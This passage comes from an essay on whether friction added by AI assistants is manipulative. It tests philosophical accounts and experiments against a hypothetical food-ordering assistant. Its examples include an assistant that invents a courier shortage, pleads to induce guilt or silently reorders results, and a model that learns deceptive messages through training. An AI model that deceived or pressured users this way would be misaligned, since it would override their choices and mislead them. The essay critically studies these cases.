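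### Pressure and weakness of will

Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers most of the examples, but it doesn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle's 2025 book *Manipulation* proposes that both induce mistakes, a view he calls the Mistake Account. Someone who falls for a trick makes the mistake of adopting a faulty belief or emotion. Someone who gives in to pressure makes the mistake of acting akratically, against her own better judgement. Noggle's *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) had already argued that manipulative pressure works only if its target does this. For instance, when a child nags for an ice cream, his father may buy it while still thinking that he shouldn't.

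This account seems to favour Dana's assistant. Noggle's 1996 article already treated temptation as manipulation, giving the example of Satan reminding Christ of his hunger while he fasts in the wilderness. By that standard, a delivery app that knew about Dana's resolution and sent her a photograph of noodles at 11 pm would be manipulating her. But if manipulative pressure makes people act against their better judgement, it is hard to see how friction that keeps Dana from doing so could be manipulative.

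The defence works only if Dana's order goes against her own better judgement. If she has thought it over and decided to make an exception tonight, but cancels because she can't bear another appeal, she acts against her judgement by cancelling. The assistant, which cannot tell these cases apart, has then caused the kind of mistake it was meant to prevent.

Suppose instead that she does think she shouldn't order. If she cancels, her choice matches her judgement, so it isn't akratic, but she may still have cancelled merely to end the conversation. If excessive guilt moved her, the guilt can count as the mistake. If the assistant only repeated "Are you sure?", she has made neither kind of mistake, and the account seems to imply that the assistant didn't manipulate her. Noggle suggests that the account could also be stated in terms of tracking reasons. That version might count this case as manipulation,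 because avoiding an eighth question was not her reason for keeping her resolution.

A third possibility, and probably the most common way nagging works, is that Dana concludes the food is no longer worth the trouble. Giving up is then the sensible choice, given the friction the assistant has added, and she makes no mistake. Either this is not manipulation, which is hard to believe of nagging, or some manipulative pressure works without akrasia. According to the Stanford entry, it remains to be seen whether Noggle's claim about akrasia will prove convincing, and this case is a good reason to doubt it.

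### Not caring how it works

The pleading is the same whether Dana is weak-willed, has made an exception, or is tired of arguing. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk argues that this kind of indifference makes influence manipulative. He defines manipulation as negligent influence, in which the manipulator's reason for choosing a method is not that it reveals reasons to the other person. A method reveals reasons if it makes that person more likely to do what they have reason to do because they recognise those reasons. A picture or a display of emotion can do this as well as an argument. An influencer avoids manipulation only if the method does reveal reasons and the influencer would have chosen a different one if it hadn't.

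This account covers the pleading, the disguised delay and probably the silent redirect. Klenk points out that a cafeteria manager who promotes healthy food doesn't want students to reason badly, which the trickery account seems to require of a manipulator, but chooses a method without regard to their reasoning. The silent redirect is similar if its designer cares only whether Dana cooks.

On Klenk's account, the reminder can also be manipulative. One of Klenk's cases is a politician who doesn't care about the environment but gives voters good arguments for protecting it because those arguments win votes. Klenk counts this as manipulation. Suppose a product team tests twenty messages on people like Dana and keeps whichever stops the most orders. The reminder wins, but the team would have used the lie about couriers just as readily. On Klenk's account, the team's reminder is manipulative, even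 though another team might write the same sentence to inform her. This seems wrong as a description of what happens to Dana, who hears one true thing and gets her food. But it is a fair criticism of the team, which may choose the lie after its next round of tests.

Marcia Baron also looks at the influencer, in a 2003 paper that the Stanford entry discusses. She treats manipulativeness as the vice of trying too hard to influence other people, or doing so in the wrong way, at the wrong time or for the wrong ends. The opposite vice is doing too little, as when a host lets a drunk guest drive home. On this view, an assistant that silently placed Dana's order every night could also be at fault for doing too little, though the fault would be small because so little is at stake.

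Baron's idea fits the pleading well but is too broad as a definition. The entry imagines someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide for herself and has made clear that she doesn't want them. An assistant that answered each of Dana's orders with an accurate summary of research on late eating would likewise show the vice of excess without manipulating her.

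### When nobody intended it

Accounts that depend on the influencer's attitude assume that the influencer has one, but a trained model may not. Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, describes a social media platform whose AI quickly learns which videos each user is most likely to click on and builds a personal feed to maximise engagement. Suppose, similarly, that the provider of Dana's assistant trains it to reduce orders that users later say they regret, and the training strengthens whichever replies achieve this. The assistant might learn to say that it is looking for couriers, although nobody at the company wrote that message or wanted it.

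The Stanford entry sets out several ways to describe such a case. One could say that manipulation requires no intention or other state of mind, or that it does require intention, so the system isn't manipulating anyone. According to the entry, many people will probably find both answers unappealing. Some philosophers take a middle position, that such systems manipulate in a looser sense or exert "manipulation-like" influences. On a view like Klenk's, a system manipulates if the way it works shows no concern for how it influences people. One could also attribute the manipulation to designers who did not take enough care to prevent it.

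Manipulation may not require a conscious plan, even among people. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, but she doesn't consciously intend to. Baron thinks it is enough that someone aims to get their way and is reckless about how, even if they are unaware of having this aim. These arguments weaken the requirement of intention, but they concern people, who have motives, and it is disputed whether a language model has anything comparable.

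Noggle's 1996 account does worst here. If the model has no view about what Dana ought to believe or feel, it cannot be trying to move her away from that ideal, so nothing it says could be manipulative, even if she is left waiting for a courier who does not exist. For the same reason, companion apps that try to keep departing users would not be manipulative if their models learned their farewell messages in training.

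It seems better to judge the message separately from the people responsible for it. The message about couriers is deceptive in its effect, whoever or whatever produced it, and Dana can object to it for that reason. Whether anyone is to blame depends on how much care the provider took. The provider has been careless, in roughly Klenk's sense, if it rewards its model for cancelled orders and never reads what the model says, but not if it checks the model's messages for lies and appeals to guilt and retrains the model when it finds them, even if one gets through.

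### A matter of degree

This separation is easier on an account that does not treat intention as essential. Cohen (2025), in a book chapter also called *Manipulation*, argues that manipulation is a cluster concept, which means that it has a set of criteria but none of them is necessary. According to the Stanford entry, the criteria include:

- intending to influence someone as if operating a mechanism
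- getting into her head
- exploiting her psychological vulnerabilities
- lacking transparency
- having effects she does not want
- departing from what people would expect in the situation

An influence may meet more or fewer of these criteria, and most of them can be met by degree, so there is no sharp boundary between manipulation and other influence. On Klenk's account, by contrast, an influence is either manipulative or it isn't.

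The disguised delay meets several of the criteria. It isn't transparent, it has an effect Dana doesn't want, and it isn't what she expects from a progress message. The pleading is transparent, but it exploits her guilt, uses what the assistant knows about her, and is surprising from a food-ordering assistant. The silent redirect has a hidden motive, but it is less manipulative than either because it only adds a little scrolling. The reminder uses something she once said but meets hardly any of the other criteria. None of these judgements requires the model to have intentions.

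The drawback of this flexibility is that Cohen applies the word "manipulation" very widely. He includes calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means to make a conversation go more smoothly, and he concludes that manipulation is not even typically bad. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, he also rejects the claim that it necessarily shows disrespect. If he is right, calling pleading manipulative does little to settle whether a provider's assistant may plead with Dana. The provider would have to consider the guilt and the repetition themselves.

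### Helping someone keep to her own decision

Dana's assistant has an excuse that most manipulators lack, because it is helping her do what she decided to do. The Stanford entry's case of Irving, who manipulates Tonya into keeping her resolve to leave an abusive partner, is a good test of that excuse.

If manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy, it is hard to see what is wrong with manipulation that supports an autonomous decision. Someone who holds this view could accept that Irving does nothing wrong, even pro tanto, but that is hard to reconcile with the thought that he would have done better to help Tonya honestly. The entry replies on behalf of the autonomy view that Irving undermines Tonya's autonomy for the moment but strengthens it overall, which would explain why his act is pro tanto wrong but justified. People who think it wrong to undermine someone's autonomy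 even for the sake of her later autonomy cannot give this reply.

Massimo Renzo explains the remaining wrong differently. He grants that a well-meaning manipulator may be serving the other person's goal, but says the manipulator does not treat her as "free to choose whether to pursue your own ends and how." Irving decides for Tonya that she will keep her resolution, and how. This is the most natural complaint about the case, and it also applies to Dana's. Her resolution gave the assistant a goal to help with, but she did not hand over the choice of method or the decision whether to make an exception.

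The assistant could help her keep her resolution, but it was still up to her to choose the method and decide whether to make an exception.

Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, and that wrongful cases are wrong because they infringe some other right. That explains the disguised delay if Dana has a right not to be lied to, but it is less clear which right the silent redirect infringes. Baron thinks the presumption against manipulation sometimes disappears, as it plausibly does when players bluff in a game. Dana has not agreed to any such game with her assistant, so the presumption still applies.

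Even if Irving's manipulation is justified, the assistant's may not be. In the entry's original example, Irving has already tried giving Tonya reasons without success, and an assistant might offer the same defence once Dana has ignored its reminder. But only a late meal is at stake, so the assistant should treat Dana's yes as her decision, not as permission to try a worse way of influencing her.

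### How the accounts compare

The table compares these accounts with two from the debate about bypassing reason. It uses the objective version of the trickery account and is based on the assumption that the provider chose the reminder, the question and the open delay because they help Dana consider her reasons.

| Account | Reminder | Question | Open delay | Disguised delay | Silent redirect | Pleading |
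|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | No | No | Yes | Probably | No |
| Worse response to reasons | No | No | Only if tedium replaces thought | Yes | Disputed | Yes, if the guilt is excessive |
| Trickery | No, unless it gives the resolution undue weight | No | No | Yes | Probably, if she takes first place to mean best match | Yes, if the guilt is excessive |
| Pressure | No | Slight | Slight | Doubtful: she blames the couriers | No | Yes |
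| Mistake | No | No | No | Yes | As for trickery | Often, but not if she gives up sensibly |
| Carelessness | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, if only the result matters to the designer | Yes |
| Vice of excess | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| Cluster | Hardly | Slightly | Slightly | Strongly | Somewhat | Strongly |
| Overall | Shared: not manipulative | Mostly shared: not manipulative | Mostly shared: not manipulative | Nearly shared: manipulative | Disputed | Mostly shared: manipulative, for different reasons |

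The accounts differ on the silent redirect partly because none of them settles what Dana takes the order of the list to mean. If she ignores the order and just looks for the restaurant, the list hardly influences her.

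## What experiments show friction does to thinking and behaviour

Open delays can be defended as an aid to reasoning only if people use the pause to think. Experiments can test whether they do, although it is much easier to count people's actions than to find out whether they thought first.

### Writing with an obstructive chatbot

Chen and Gero built six chatbots that each put a different obstacle in the user's way. Their 24 participants wrote one short paragraph with each of these, one with a plain chatbot and one unaided, on subjects such as nuclear power and universal basic income. The six obstacles were:

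- Questions only: the chatbot gives no answers and asks questions that challenge the user's premises.
- Long prompt: the user must write at least 20 words, and the reply is about half as long as the prompt.
- One sentence: each reply is a single sentence.
- Timed view: the user can see the reply for only 15 seconds at a time.
- Four keys: the reply stays blurred unless the user holds down four keys at once.
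- Draft first: the user must write a tentative answer before the chatbot replies.

After each paragraph, participants rated their workload and, on a scale of 1 to 5, how strongly they felt the writing was their own. Later they did 50 sums to clear their short-term memory. They then wrote down whatever they could remember of each paragraph, and two researchers scored their recall from 0 to 1. Participants also tried to pick out one of their own sentences from a set of four.

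With the plain chatbot, people on average took 3.15 minutes, rated their ownership at 2.00 and scored 0.38 for recall. The table shows how much higher the averages were in the other conditions.

| Condition | Extra minutes | Extra workload | Gain in ownership | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing unaided | 1.33 | 3.44 | 2.71 | 0.50 |
| Questions only | 2.96 | 5.59 | 2.25 | 0.40 |
| Long prompt | 3.41 | 5.73 | 1.92 | 0.23 |
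| One sentence | 2.0 to 2.3 | 4.56 | 1.38 | 0.21 |
| Timed view | 2.0 to 2.3 | 5.65 | 1.21 | 0.29 |
| Draft first | 2.0 to 2.3 | 2.13 | 1.04 | 0.07 |
| Four keys | 2.0 to 2.3 | 4.55 | 1.00 | 0.23 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the gain in recall from drafting first. In the sentence test, people chose correctly 63 per cent of the time after using the plain chatbot, and significantly more often with only two of the other designs, questions-only and one-sentence.

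All six obstacles made people feel that the writing was more their own, and most helped them remember it. But people felt more ownership and remembered more when they wrote unaided than with any of the obstacles, and writing unaided was quicker than all of them. Friction might still be worthwhile if it led to better paragraphs, but Chen and Gero did not grade the paragraphs, and participants' ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly between conditions.

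The workload ratings also suggest that effort and frustration have different causes. Compared with the plain chatbot, unaided writing raised mental demand by 6.71 points, a larger increase than four of the six obstacles caused, but raised frustration by only 1.71. Among the obstacles, drafting first raised frustration by 2.29, and the other five raised it by 5.74 to 7.58. People seem to have minded the obstacles much more than the thinking. One participant said the designs that kept hiding the text left them working out "how to deal with this sudden loss of info" when they wanted to develop their ideas.

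The questions-only chatbot is the closest of the six to the question Dana gets. One participant liked it for "giving directions on what you can think about". Another had already settled on an argument and wanted facts to support it, so they found the questions only frustrating. Dana's reaction could also depend on whether she has already made up her mind.

Some participants satisfied the 20-word rule without thinking any harder. One padded short prompts with repeated letters, and another pasted in text the chatbot had already written. Dana could similarly answer without thinking by typing "food" every night.

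Where recall improved, reflection may not be the reason. People tend to remember sentences they composed themselves, and most of the obstacles either made copying difficult or left more of the writing to the user. People who drafted first had to form a view before they saw the chatbot's, but the chatbot could then supply finished prose, and they did not remember their paragraphs significantly better. The memory test may mainly have measured who composed the text. That is a reasonable measure of involvement in writing, but it doesn't apply to Dana, who only has to make a decision.

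### Questions that take time without improving judgement

When a task has right answers, researchers can check whether extra thinking helps. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge whether 40 factual claims were true. Participants gave a first answer and said how sure they were. They could then ask for advice and change their minds. The researchers had written the advice by hand in eight styles, using each style for five claims.

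The plainest style was to state the fact that showed whether the claim was true. A Socratic style used questions about what was missing. For example, the response to the claim that Phil Knight founded the sportswear company ASICS included his role at Nike and a question about how Nike and ASICS were connected. Another style was to raise alternative interpretations, such as whether a man born in "Georgia" might have come from the country rather than the US state.

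On average, participants judged 56 per cent of the claims correctly before advice and 72 per cent after it. But people who got Socratic questions did not significantly improve in accuracy, and they took 18.3 seconds longer than people who got the plain fact. Alternative interpretations took about 19 seconds longer on average, but the times varied so much that this difference was not significant. The gain in accuracy was not significant either. Participants called this style confusing and ranked it among the worst. Across the study, those who found a style slow or confusing also tended to find it frustrating.

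People took 11.7 seconds longer when the answer was explained step by step than when they were given the plain fact, but their accuracy was about 22 percentage points higher. The time people spend on a decision is therefore poor evidence of how well they are thinking about it. Their own reports are also poor evidence. Participants named both questioning styles among those that had made them reflect most, even though neither significantly improved their answers. Their favourite style, which surrounded the fact with related details, did not significantly improve accuracy either.

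Confidence also rose after every style of advice, whether or not accuracy did. Dana might likewise answer the assistant's question and feel surer about her order without having thought about it any more carefully. Or she might learn to ignore the question, like the participant who stopped reading the doubtful questions and relied on the statement that came before them.

This is weaker evidence against Dana's question than it first appears. The Socratic advice left out a fact that the plain advice included, and someone who doesn't know how two companies are related can't work it out by reflecting, whereas Dana knows why she wants the food. The study also had a small sample for each style, and because 26 of the 40 claims were false, advice that merely made people suspicious could have raised their scores. The study does count against the assumption that a question must help because it makes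 people stop. If Dana no longer has her resolution in mind, the reminder is likely to help her more than the question, since the reminder gives her the relevant fact.

An earlier experiment gave no clearer support for friction. *Investigating Interaction Friction in Generative AI* (Malaguti, Karran and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain chatbot, a chatbot that added a summary or a form, and no AI. People found AI more useful than no AI, but the added friction did not significantly change how useful they found it, how much mental effort they reported or how well they did the task. Any effect may have been too small for the experiment to detect, but the result is not good evidence that a summary or a form improves decisions.

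### Interrupting a habit

People in these experiments worked on tasks that researchers had set. Dana's order is more like opening Instagram, which many people do without meaning to. When someone tries to open an app like Instagram, the phone app one sec shows a message, makes them wait a few seconds and then lets them continue or turn back. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) reports that 280 people who used it for six weeks, on apps they had chosen themselves, turned back in 36 per cent of their attempts on average.

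*Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a paper on predicting which social media sessions people will regret, puts the total fall in app openings over the six weeks at 57 per cent. According to TIME, part of this fall came from people turning back at the pause, and the rest from people making fewer attempts to open the apps.

That is a large change, but one sec may not have caused all of it. People who install such an app already want to cut down, and some would probably have done so anyway. *A Mobile Intervention for Self-Efficacious and Goal-Directed Smartphone Use* reports a trial with 232 people in which another app reduced phone use, but no more than a comparison group's "digital detox" did. The one sec study also had a commercial connection, since Riedel, one of its three authors, made the app.

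Grüning and colleagues also examined the message, the wait and the option to turn back separately. The option to turn back reduced use most, according to the summary in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, 2024). This counts against the idea that the value of friction lies in the delay, because an exit button makes giving up as easy as carrying on without slowing anyone down.

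The reminder already lets Dana cancel the order, because she can answer no to "Order anyway?" The open delay as described has a button to skip the wait but none to cancel the order. To prevent more orders, its designer might do better to add "Cancel the order" beside "Skip the wait" than to make the wait longer. This would also be fairer to Dana, because the screen would show both of her options.

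Another reason for caution is that Dana's ten-minute wait is a hundred times as long as the standard six-second pause in one sec. A short pause may be enough to make someone notice what they are doing. Ten minutes could also let a craving fade, or just annoy them, and the one sec results don't show which would happen.

It is also unclear what turning back shows about a person's thinking. Someone who sees the button may press it because she remembers that she meant to go to bed, or equally just because it is there. In both cases, she opens Instagram less and the app records the same press.

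### Whether the effect lasts

Friction that works in the first week may not work in the tenth, once people know what to expect. Haliburton and colleagues looked at the records of 1,039 people who were already using the app one sec, over an average of 13.4 weeks. One sec had interrupted them more than 1.3 million times. They turned back a third of the time and otherwise carried on to the app they were opening.

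Over time, people tried to open the target apps less often, with the steepest drop at first. They also became less likely to turn back when interrupted, so a growing share of their attempts went through.

The falling share could mean one sec was working. If people had stopped opening Instagram out of habit, most of their remaining attempts would be deliberate, and they would have no reason to turn back. One user said, "Now, I usually continue to the app", because they usually had an objective in opening it. But the share would also fall if people had stopped noticing the pause. Another user said that after a couple of months the wait had become "just something that I have to do" to get into Instagram.

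Both explanations are probably true of some people, but we can't tell them apart from the records, which don't include why anyone opened an app. The same problem would arise with Dana's assistant. Suppose she cancels half her late orders in the first month of reminders and a tenth in the third. She may now order only when she really wants to, or she may tap "yes" without reading. If she also asked for food less often, that would be weak evidence for the first explanation, since people order less for many reasons.

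Users' behaviour after breaks from the app suggests that it suppressed the habit more than ended it. About a quarter of users stopped using the app for two days or more at least once, most often starting on a Friday. When they returned, they tried to open the target apps often at first, but their attempts fell steeply within hours. Some users did report lasting change, including one who had cut daily screen time from three hours to less than one and felt that the new routine was secure after two months.

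These users are also probably the people the app worked best for. The researchers recruited them through a banner inside one sec, so anyone who had found it useless and deleted it would not have seen the invitation. A much smaller study, *Active nudging towards digital well-being*, tested built-in iPhone prompts on 17 people for a week. It found no significant evidence that the prompts reduced screen time, and old patterns of use began to return after a few days. With so few people, the study shows little more than that such effects can fade quickly.

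### Less use is not the same as more reflection

If a provider judged friction only by how much it reduced a behaviour, the harshest designs might score best. *Before You Scroll Again* cites a review of digital self-control tools in which strong lockouts worked better than notifications, although users often found them frustrating. By the same measure, the disguised delay might be the best of Dana's six versions, since she can end the wait only by giving up the meal. The pleading might also do well. Neither result would show that she had thought about her decision, since she might only have wanted to get away from her assistant.

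The goodbye messages on companion apps also changed behaviour, and people seem to have stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger. Behaviour can change because people reflect, but also because they are bored, irritated or deceived, or because they just press the nearest button. Fewer late orders would be evidence of reflection only if a study ruled out these other explanations.

Wellspent is an app whose prompts are much like Dana's reminder. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* describes a trial in which half of 70 iPhone users got its full-screen reminders for three weeks. A reminder appeared whenever they went over a time limit they had set themselves, and they could quit or continue. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* reports that people who got the reminders spent less time than the others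 on their most troublesome apps and scored better on a measure of problematic phone use. But their self-efficacy, roughly their confidence that they could control what they did, did not significantly improve.

This is among the most encouraging results for the reminder, because the trial was randomised, people set their own limits, and anyone could continue. It doesn't show that they thought harder about their phones, since they may have needed only to notice that their time was up. That would be enough to defend the reminder, which is meant to do little more than remind Dana of her own resolution. The question and the open delay need stronger evidence, because they burden her more and the argument for them is that she will think while she answers or waits.

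Tailoring an interruption to the person may not strengthen its effect on behaviour. *MindShift* (2023) tested an intervention that used a language model to respond to people's mental states, making it closer to Dana's assistant than a fixed pop-up would be. People opened the apps they had restricted 74.3 times a day at baseline, 65.3 times with this intervention (about 12 per cent fewer) and 63.6 times with a simpler version (about 14 per cent fewer). The two versions hardly differed on this measure, so an assistant would need a reason other than preventing more orders to use what it knows about Dana's moods.

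Better evidence would start from what people intend to do. *To Stop or Not to Stop* (2026) defines problematic phone use as a gap between intending to stop and carrying on, rather than as a large number of hours. The researchers asked 37 Android users about their intentions during the day, for at least two weeks, and compared the answers with what they then did. The researchers did not test friction, but their measure suits Dana's case because it separates an evening when she orders despite intending not to from one when she has decided to make an exception.

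Researchers could use such a measure to check which orders friction prevents as well as how many. In an invented example, people would regret 40 of 100 late orders and be happy with the other 60. One design stops 12 of the regretted orders and 18 of the others. A second stops 26 of the regretted orders and only 4 of the others. Both reduce orders by 30 per cent, but the first stops both kinds at the same rate, as a broken button would, while the second mostly stops orders people would regret. The South Korean waiting period for divorce seems to have been similarly selective.

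Selective friction might still work without prompting reflection. If a craving faded during the wait but a considered wish for noodles did not, Dana would cancel only the orders she would have regretted, without having thought about any of them. To find out whether she had reflected, researchers would have to ask her what she had considered, and Sabouri and colleagues' results suggest that people's reports of their own reflection are an uncertain guide. It is easier to ask her the next morning whether she is glad of the outcome, but she will no longer be hungry and may judge her earlier hunger too harshly.

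## Transparency: telling the user about the friction

An assistant could stop the same orders by telling Dana about the wait it adds or by blaming the couriers for the delay. A record of her orders would not show which it had done, but Dana would care whether it had told her the truth. Many people think an assistant should be open about any friction it adds, though it can be open about some aspects and not others.

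### What there is to disclose

An assistant can disclose that friction is present, how it works, what it is for and who benefits from it. The open delay and the disguised delay take the same ten minutes, but Dana learns much more from the open one:

| What Dana might want to know | Open delay | Disguised delay |
|---|---|---|
| Is the assistant slowing me down? | Yes, it says that it is holding the order | Hidden: the wait looks ordinary |
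| How does it work? | A ten-minute wait, with a button to skip it | Hidden behind a false explanation |
| What is it for? | Her wish to stop ordering late at night | Hidden |
| Who benefits? | Only partly disclosed: she isn't told whether the provider gains | Hidden |

An assistant can disclose that it has added friction without disclosing how the friction works, why it is there or who benefits from it. A user who reads "Your order is on hold" learns only that there is a delay. "We're holding your order for ten minutes to improve your experience" also explains how the delay works, but describes its purpose too vaguely to be useful. A recipe labelled "because you wanted to cook more" comes with a clear purpose, but the user would still be missing something important if a supermarket had paid for the recipe's place in the list.

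Leaving something out also differs from lying about it. If the assistant showed only a spinning circle for ten minutes, Dana would know as little about the purpose of the delay as she does when it is disguised, but she wouldn't be reasoning from a false story about couriers. The silent redirect is more like the spinning circle than the disguised delay.

### Announcing a method and noticing it

In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) asks why subliminal images seem worse than a cafeteria rearranged to encourage healthy eating. He imagines a government that splices pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme popular with people who eat badly. Thaler and Sunstein object to subliminal messages even if the government announces them beforehand, but they approve of the cafeteria. A government could announce either method, so an announcement can't be what makes the cafeteria acceptable.

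Bovens calls this kind of announcement "type interference transparency", which means disclosing what sort of psychological mechanism one will use. "Token interference transparency" means that people can recognise a particular use of it. A watchful customer can see how the food is arranged and work out why, but viewers can't spot a subliminal image without special equipment. Bovens requires only that a watchful person could, in principle, unmask each nudge. He doesn't insist on a sign beside the counter, because he thinks that such techniques "do work best in the dark". The requirement protects people who never wanted to be nudged and lets them raise the alarm if the government goes too far.

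A line in the terms of use about discouraging late orders would be type transparency. Dana can also recognise the reminder, the question, the open delay and the pleading when they happen. She can't recognise the disguised delay, because a real shortage of couriers would look the same on her screen. A warning in the terms of use that some courier messages are invented would hardly help, because she still wouldn't know whether tonight's was, and she would have reason to doubt the true ones.

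The silent redirect seems to pass Bovens's test for the same reason as the cafeteria. A watchful user can notice the recipe, which is at the top of the list and out of place after a request for takeaway. But the test protects Dana less well than it protects people in a cafeteria. Nobody else sees her list, and even if she notices the recipe, she can't easily tell whether it is there because of her resolution, an advertiser or a poor search result.

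### Hansen and Jespersen's grid

Hansen and Jespersen (2013) give a stricter definition in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*. They call a nudge transparent only if the person can reasonably be expected to recognise its intention and means from the nudge itself. Hansen later revised the definition in *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation* to require that people can also infer who designed the intervention. This addition is useful for an assistant, which might be following Dana's wishes, the provider's rules or a deal with a restaurant.

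Hansen and Jespersen also separate nudges that engage reflective thinking from those that only change automatic behaviour. Combining the two distinctions gives a grid of four kinds, each with its own safeguards:

| | Transparent | Not transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Engages reflective thinking | "Look right" painted on London streets. The designer answers for a mild disturbance and needs no special permission. | A doctor frames risks to steer a patient's choice. The designer should generally get the person's consent to each use. |
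| Changes automatic behaviour | Relaxing music as passengers board a plane. The designer should be ready to defend it and make complaining easy. | Smaller plates in a cafeteria. The designer should actively disclose it and possibly get general consent. |

They are strictest about hidden nudges that engage reflection, because people take responsibility for a decision that someone else has secretly shaped. Dana, for example, would regard a decision to cook as entirely her own.

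The reminder and the question belong in the top left of the grid. The open delay belongs there too if Dana uses the wait to think, but if her craving simply fades, the delay is more like the boarding music. The silent redirect is on the right, in the top row if she thinks about the recipe and in the bottom row if she takes whatever comes first.

Hansen and Jespersen class rearranging a cafeteria as a non-transparent nudge, but Bovens thinks it is transparent enough, so he would also classify the redirect differently. They disagree about how much effort a person can be expected to make to detect a nudge. The stricter standard seems fairer for Dana, because she is trying to get dinner, not audit a list.

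The grid works only for influences that are already mild. The disguised delay and the pleading fall outside it because they are too hard to avoid to count as nudges. If we placed them in the grid anyway, the disguised delay would need Dana's consent each time, which seems right. But the pleading would need the fewest safeguards, because it is transparent and engages her thinking.

### Defending the method in public

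Thaler and Sunstein rely on a different safeguard, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls. Under his publicity principle, a government may not choose a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its own citizens. Hansen and Jespersen quote two reasons Thaler and Sunstein give for it. A government that breaks the principle risks embarrassment if the policy comes out, and it fails to respect its citizens by treating them as tools. Thaler and Sunstein think the principle suits private organisations too.

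The provider of Dana's assistant could easily defend the reminder and the open delay in public. It could also defend the question, though some users would find it irritating. It could hardly defend the disguised delay, because it would have to tell customers that the assistant sometimes invents courier shortages, and the trick would then stop working.

The provider could defend the silent redirect by saying, "We put a quick recipe first for people who want to order less takeaway." This sounds reasonable, and many users would approve. But the provider can pass the test by having this defence ready, without ever giving it. Hansen and Jespersen similarly complain that willingness to defend a policy if necessary is compatible with straightforward paternalism.

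Whether the pleading passes the test depends on who is defending it. A delivery company might be ashamed to admit that its assistant makes customers feel guilty, while a charity opposed to takeaway might boast about it. If willingness to admit the pleading were enough, the test would favour organisations that feel no shame. A better test would require a defence that users could reasonably accept. But applying that test requires first knowing what is reasonable to do to Dana, so openness no longer settles whether the pleading is acceptable.

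### Whether disclosed nudges still work

If Bovens is right that nudges work best when people are unaware of them, designers have a practical reason to keep them secret. Hansen and Jespersen reply that some nudges work because people notice them, such as the image of a fly in a urinal that gives men something to aim at, or a sticker beside a light switch. They suspect that openness weakens a nudge mainly when people don't share its aim. If so, transparency would stop the changes that people don't want and leave the rest.

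In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document recording what treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. The form had a default already selected. The researchers told some people about the default before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them revise their choices. The default still influenced both groups.

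In a laboratory experiment, Bruns and colleagues (2018), in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, tested a default contribution to reducing carbon emissions. They told some participants that the default might influence them, others what it was for, and others both. The default raised contributions, and none of these disclosures significantly changed its effect. Lau, in *When Nudges Speak Up*, describes reactance as the pushback people make when they feel their freedom of choice is threatened. Bruns and colleagues found no evidence that reactance altered the effect of disclosure.

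These results are good news for honest designers, but less so for anyone who hopes that disclosure gives people back control. If it did, people who didn't want to follow the default should stop following it once they knew about it. Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, found that disclosure did little to protect people from defaults, and that prompting them to state their own preferences helped more. An assistant that said "I've put a recipe first because you wanted to cook more" might therefore steer Dana about as well as one that said nothing. The assistant would have no excuse for secrecy, but Dana might need to think about what she wanted tonight before the explanation helped her.

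All three studies tested defaults, and other kinds of friction may respond differently to disclosure. Someone may keep a default because changing it is a bother or because it looks like a recommendation, and both reasons can remain after the default is explained. The silent redirect is similar enough to a default for the comparison to be useful. The disguised delay works through a false belief, which disclosure would correct. The open delay takes ten minutes whatever Dana knows about it. Sabouri and colleagues' experiment can't show whether a question works differently once people know its purpose, because they represented each style of advice with a neutral animal picture and did not tell participants what the styles were.

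### When ChatGPT changed models

A dispute in September 2025 showed how much it can matter to tell users about friction when it happens. Early that month, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models are usually slower because they work through a problem before answering. Later that month, users noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages, and many objected, especially people attached to the older GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system that switched models temporarily, one message at a time. He said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

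Although the switch was not designed to make people wait, it resembles the friction in Dana's case. For their own protection, users who had chosen a fast, familiar model got a less direct and often slower reply.

In Bovens's terms, OpenAI's announcement provided type transparency. Users could also check a particular reply by asking, but they first had to suspect that something had changed. By Hansen and Jespersen's stricter standard, a switch was not transparent if nothing in the conversation revealed it. OpenAI defended the policy in public, and the defence is a serious one when a user may be in danger. People still felt that OpenAI had overridden their choice without telling them.

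A short notice beside the reply could have disclosed the change and its purpose. But a person in distress might not want to read that a computer has classified her as distressed, so the notice could say that another model was answering "because this may be a sensitive subject". Dana's assistant has even less reason to omit a notice, since nothing about her order is likely to upset her.

### The developers' published rules

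OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both publish long documents about how their models should behave. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI commits not to let its models be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. It also promises to be transparent with people about the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour, mainly through the Spec itself. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about an earlier version, describes a rule against steering users in pursuit of an agenda.

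In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue, and will never use system messages (the instructions a model receives before a conversation) to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. An August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

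These rules are easier to apply to a selfish provider than to a well-meaning one. They would plainly count against paid placement of the recipe. If nobody has paid, the designer could argue that the assistant has no agenda of its own. But the Spec's examples of steering include selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts, and the redirect involves a little of each.

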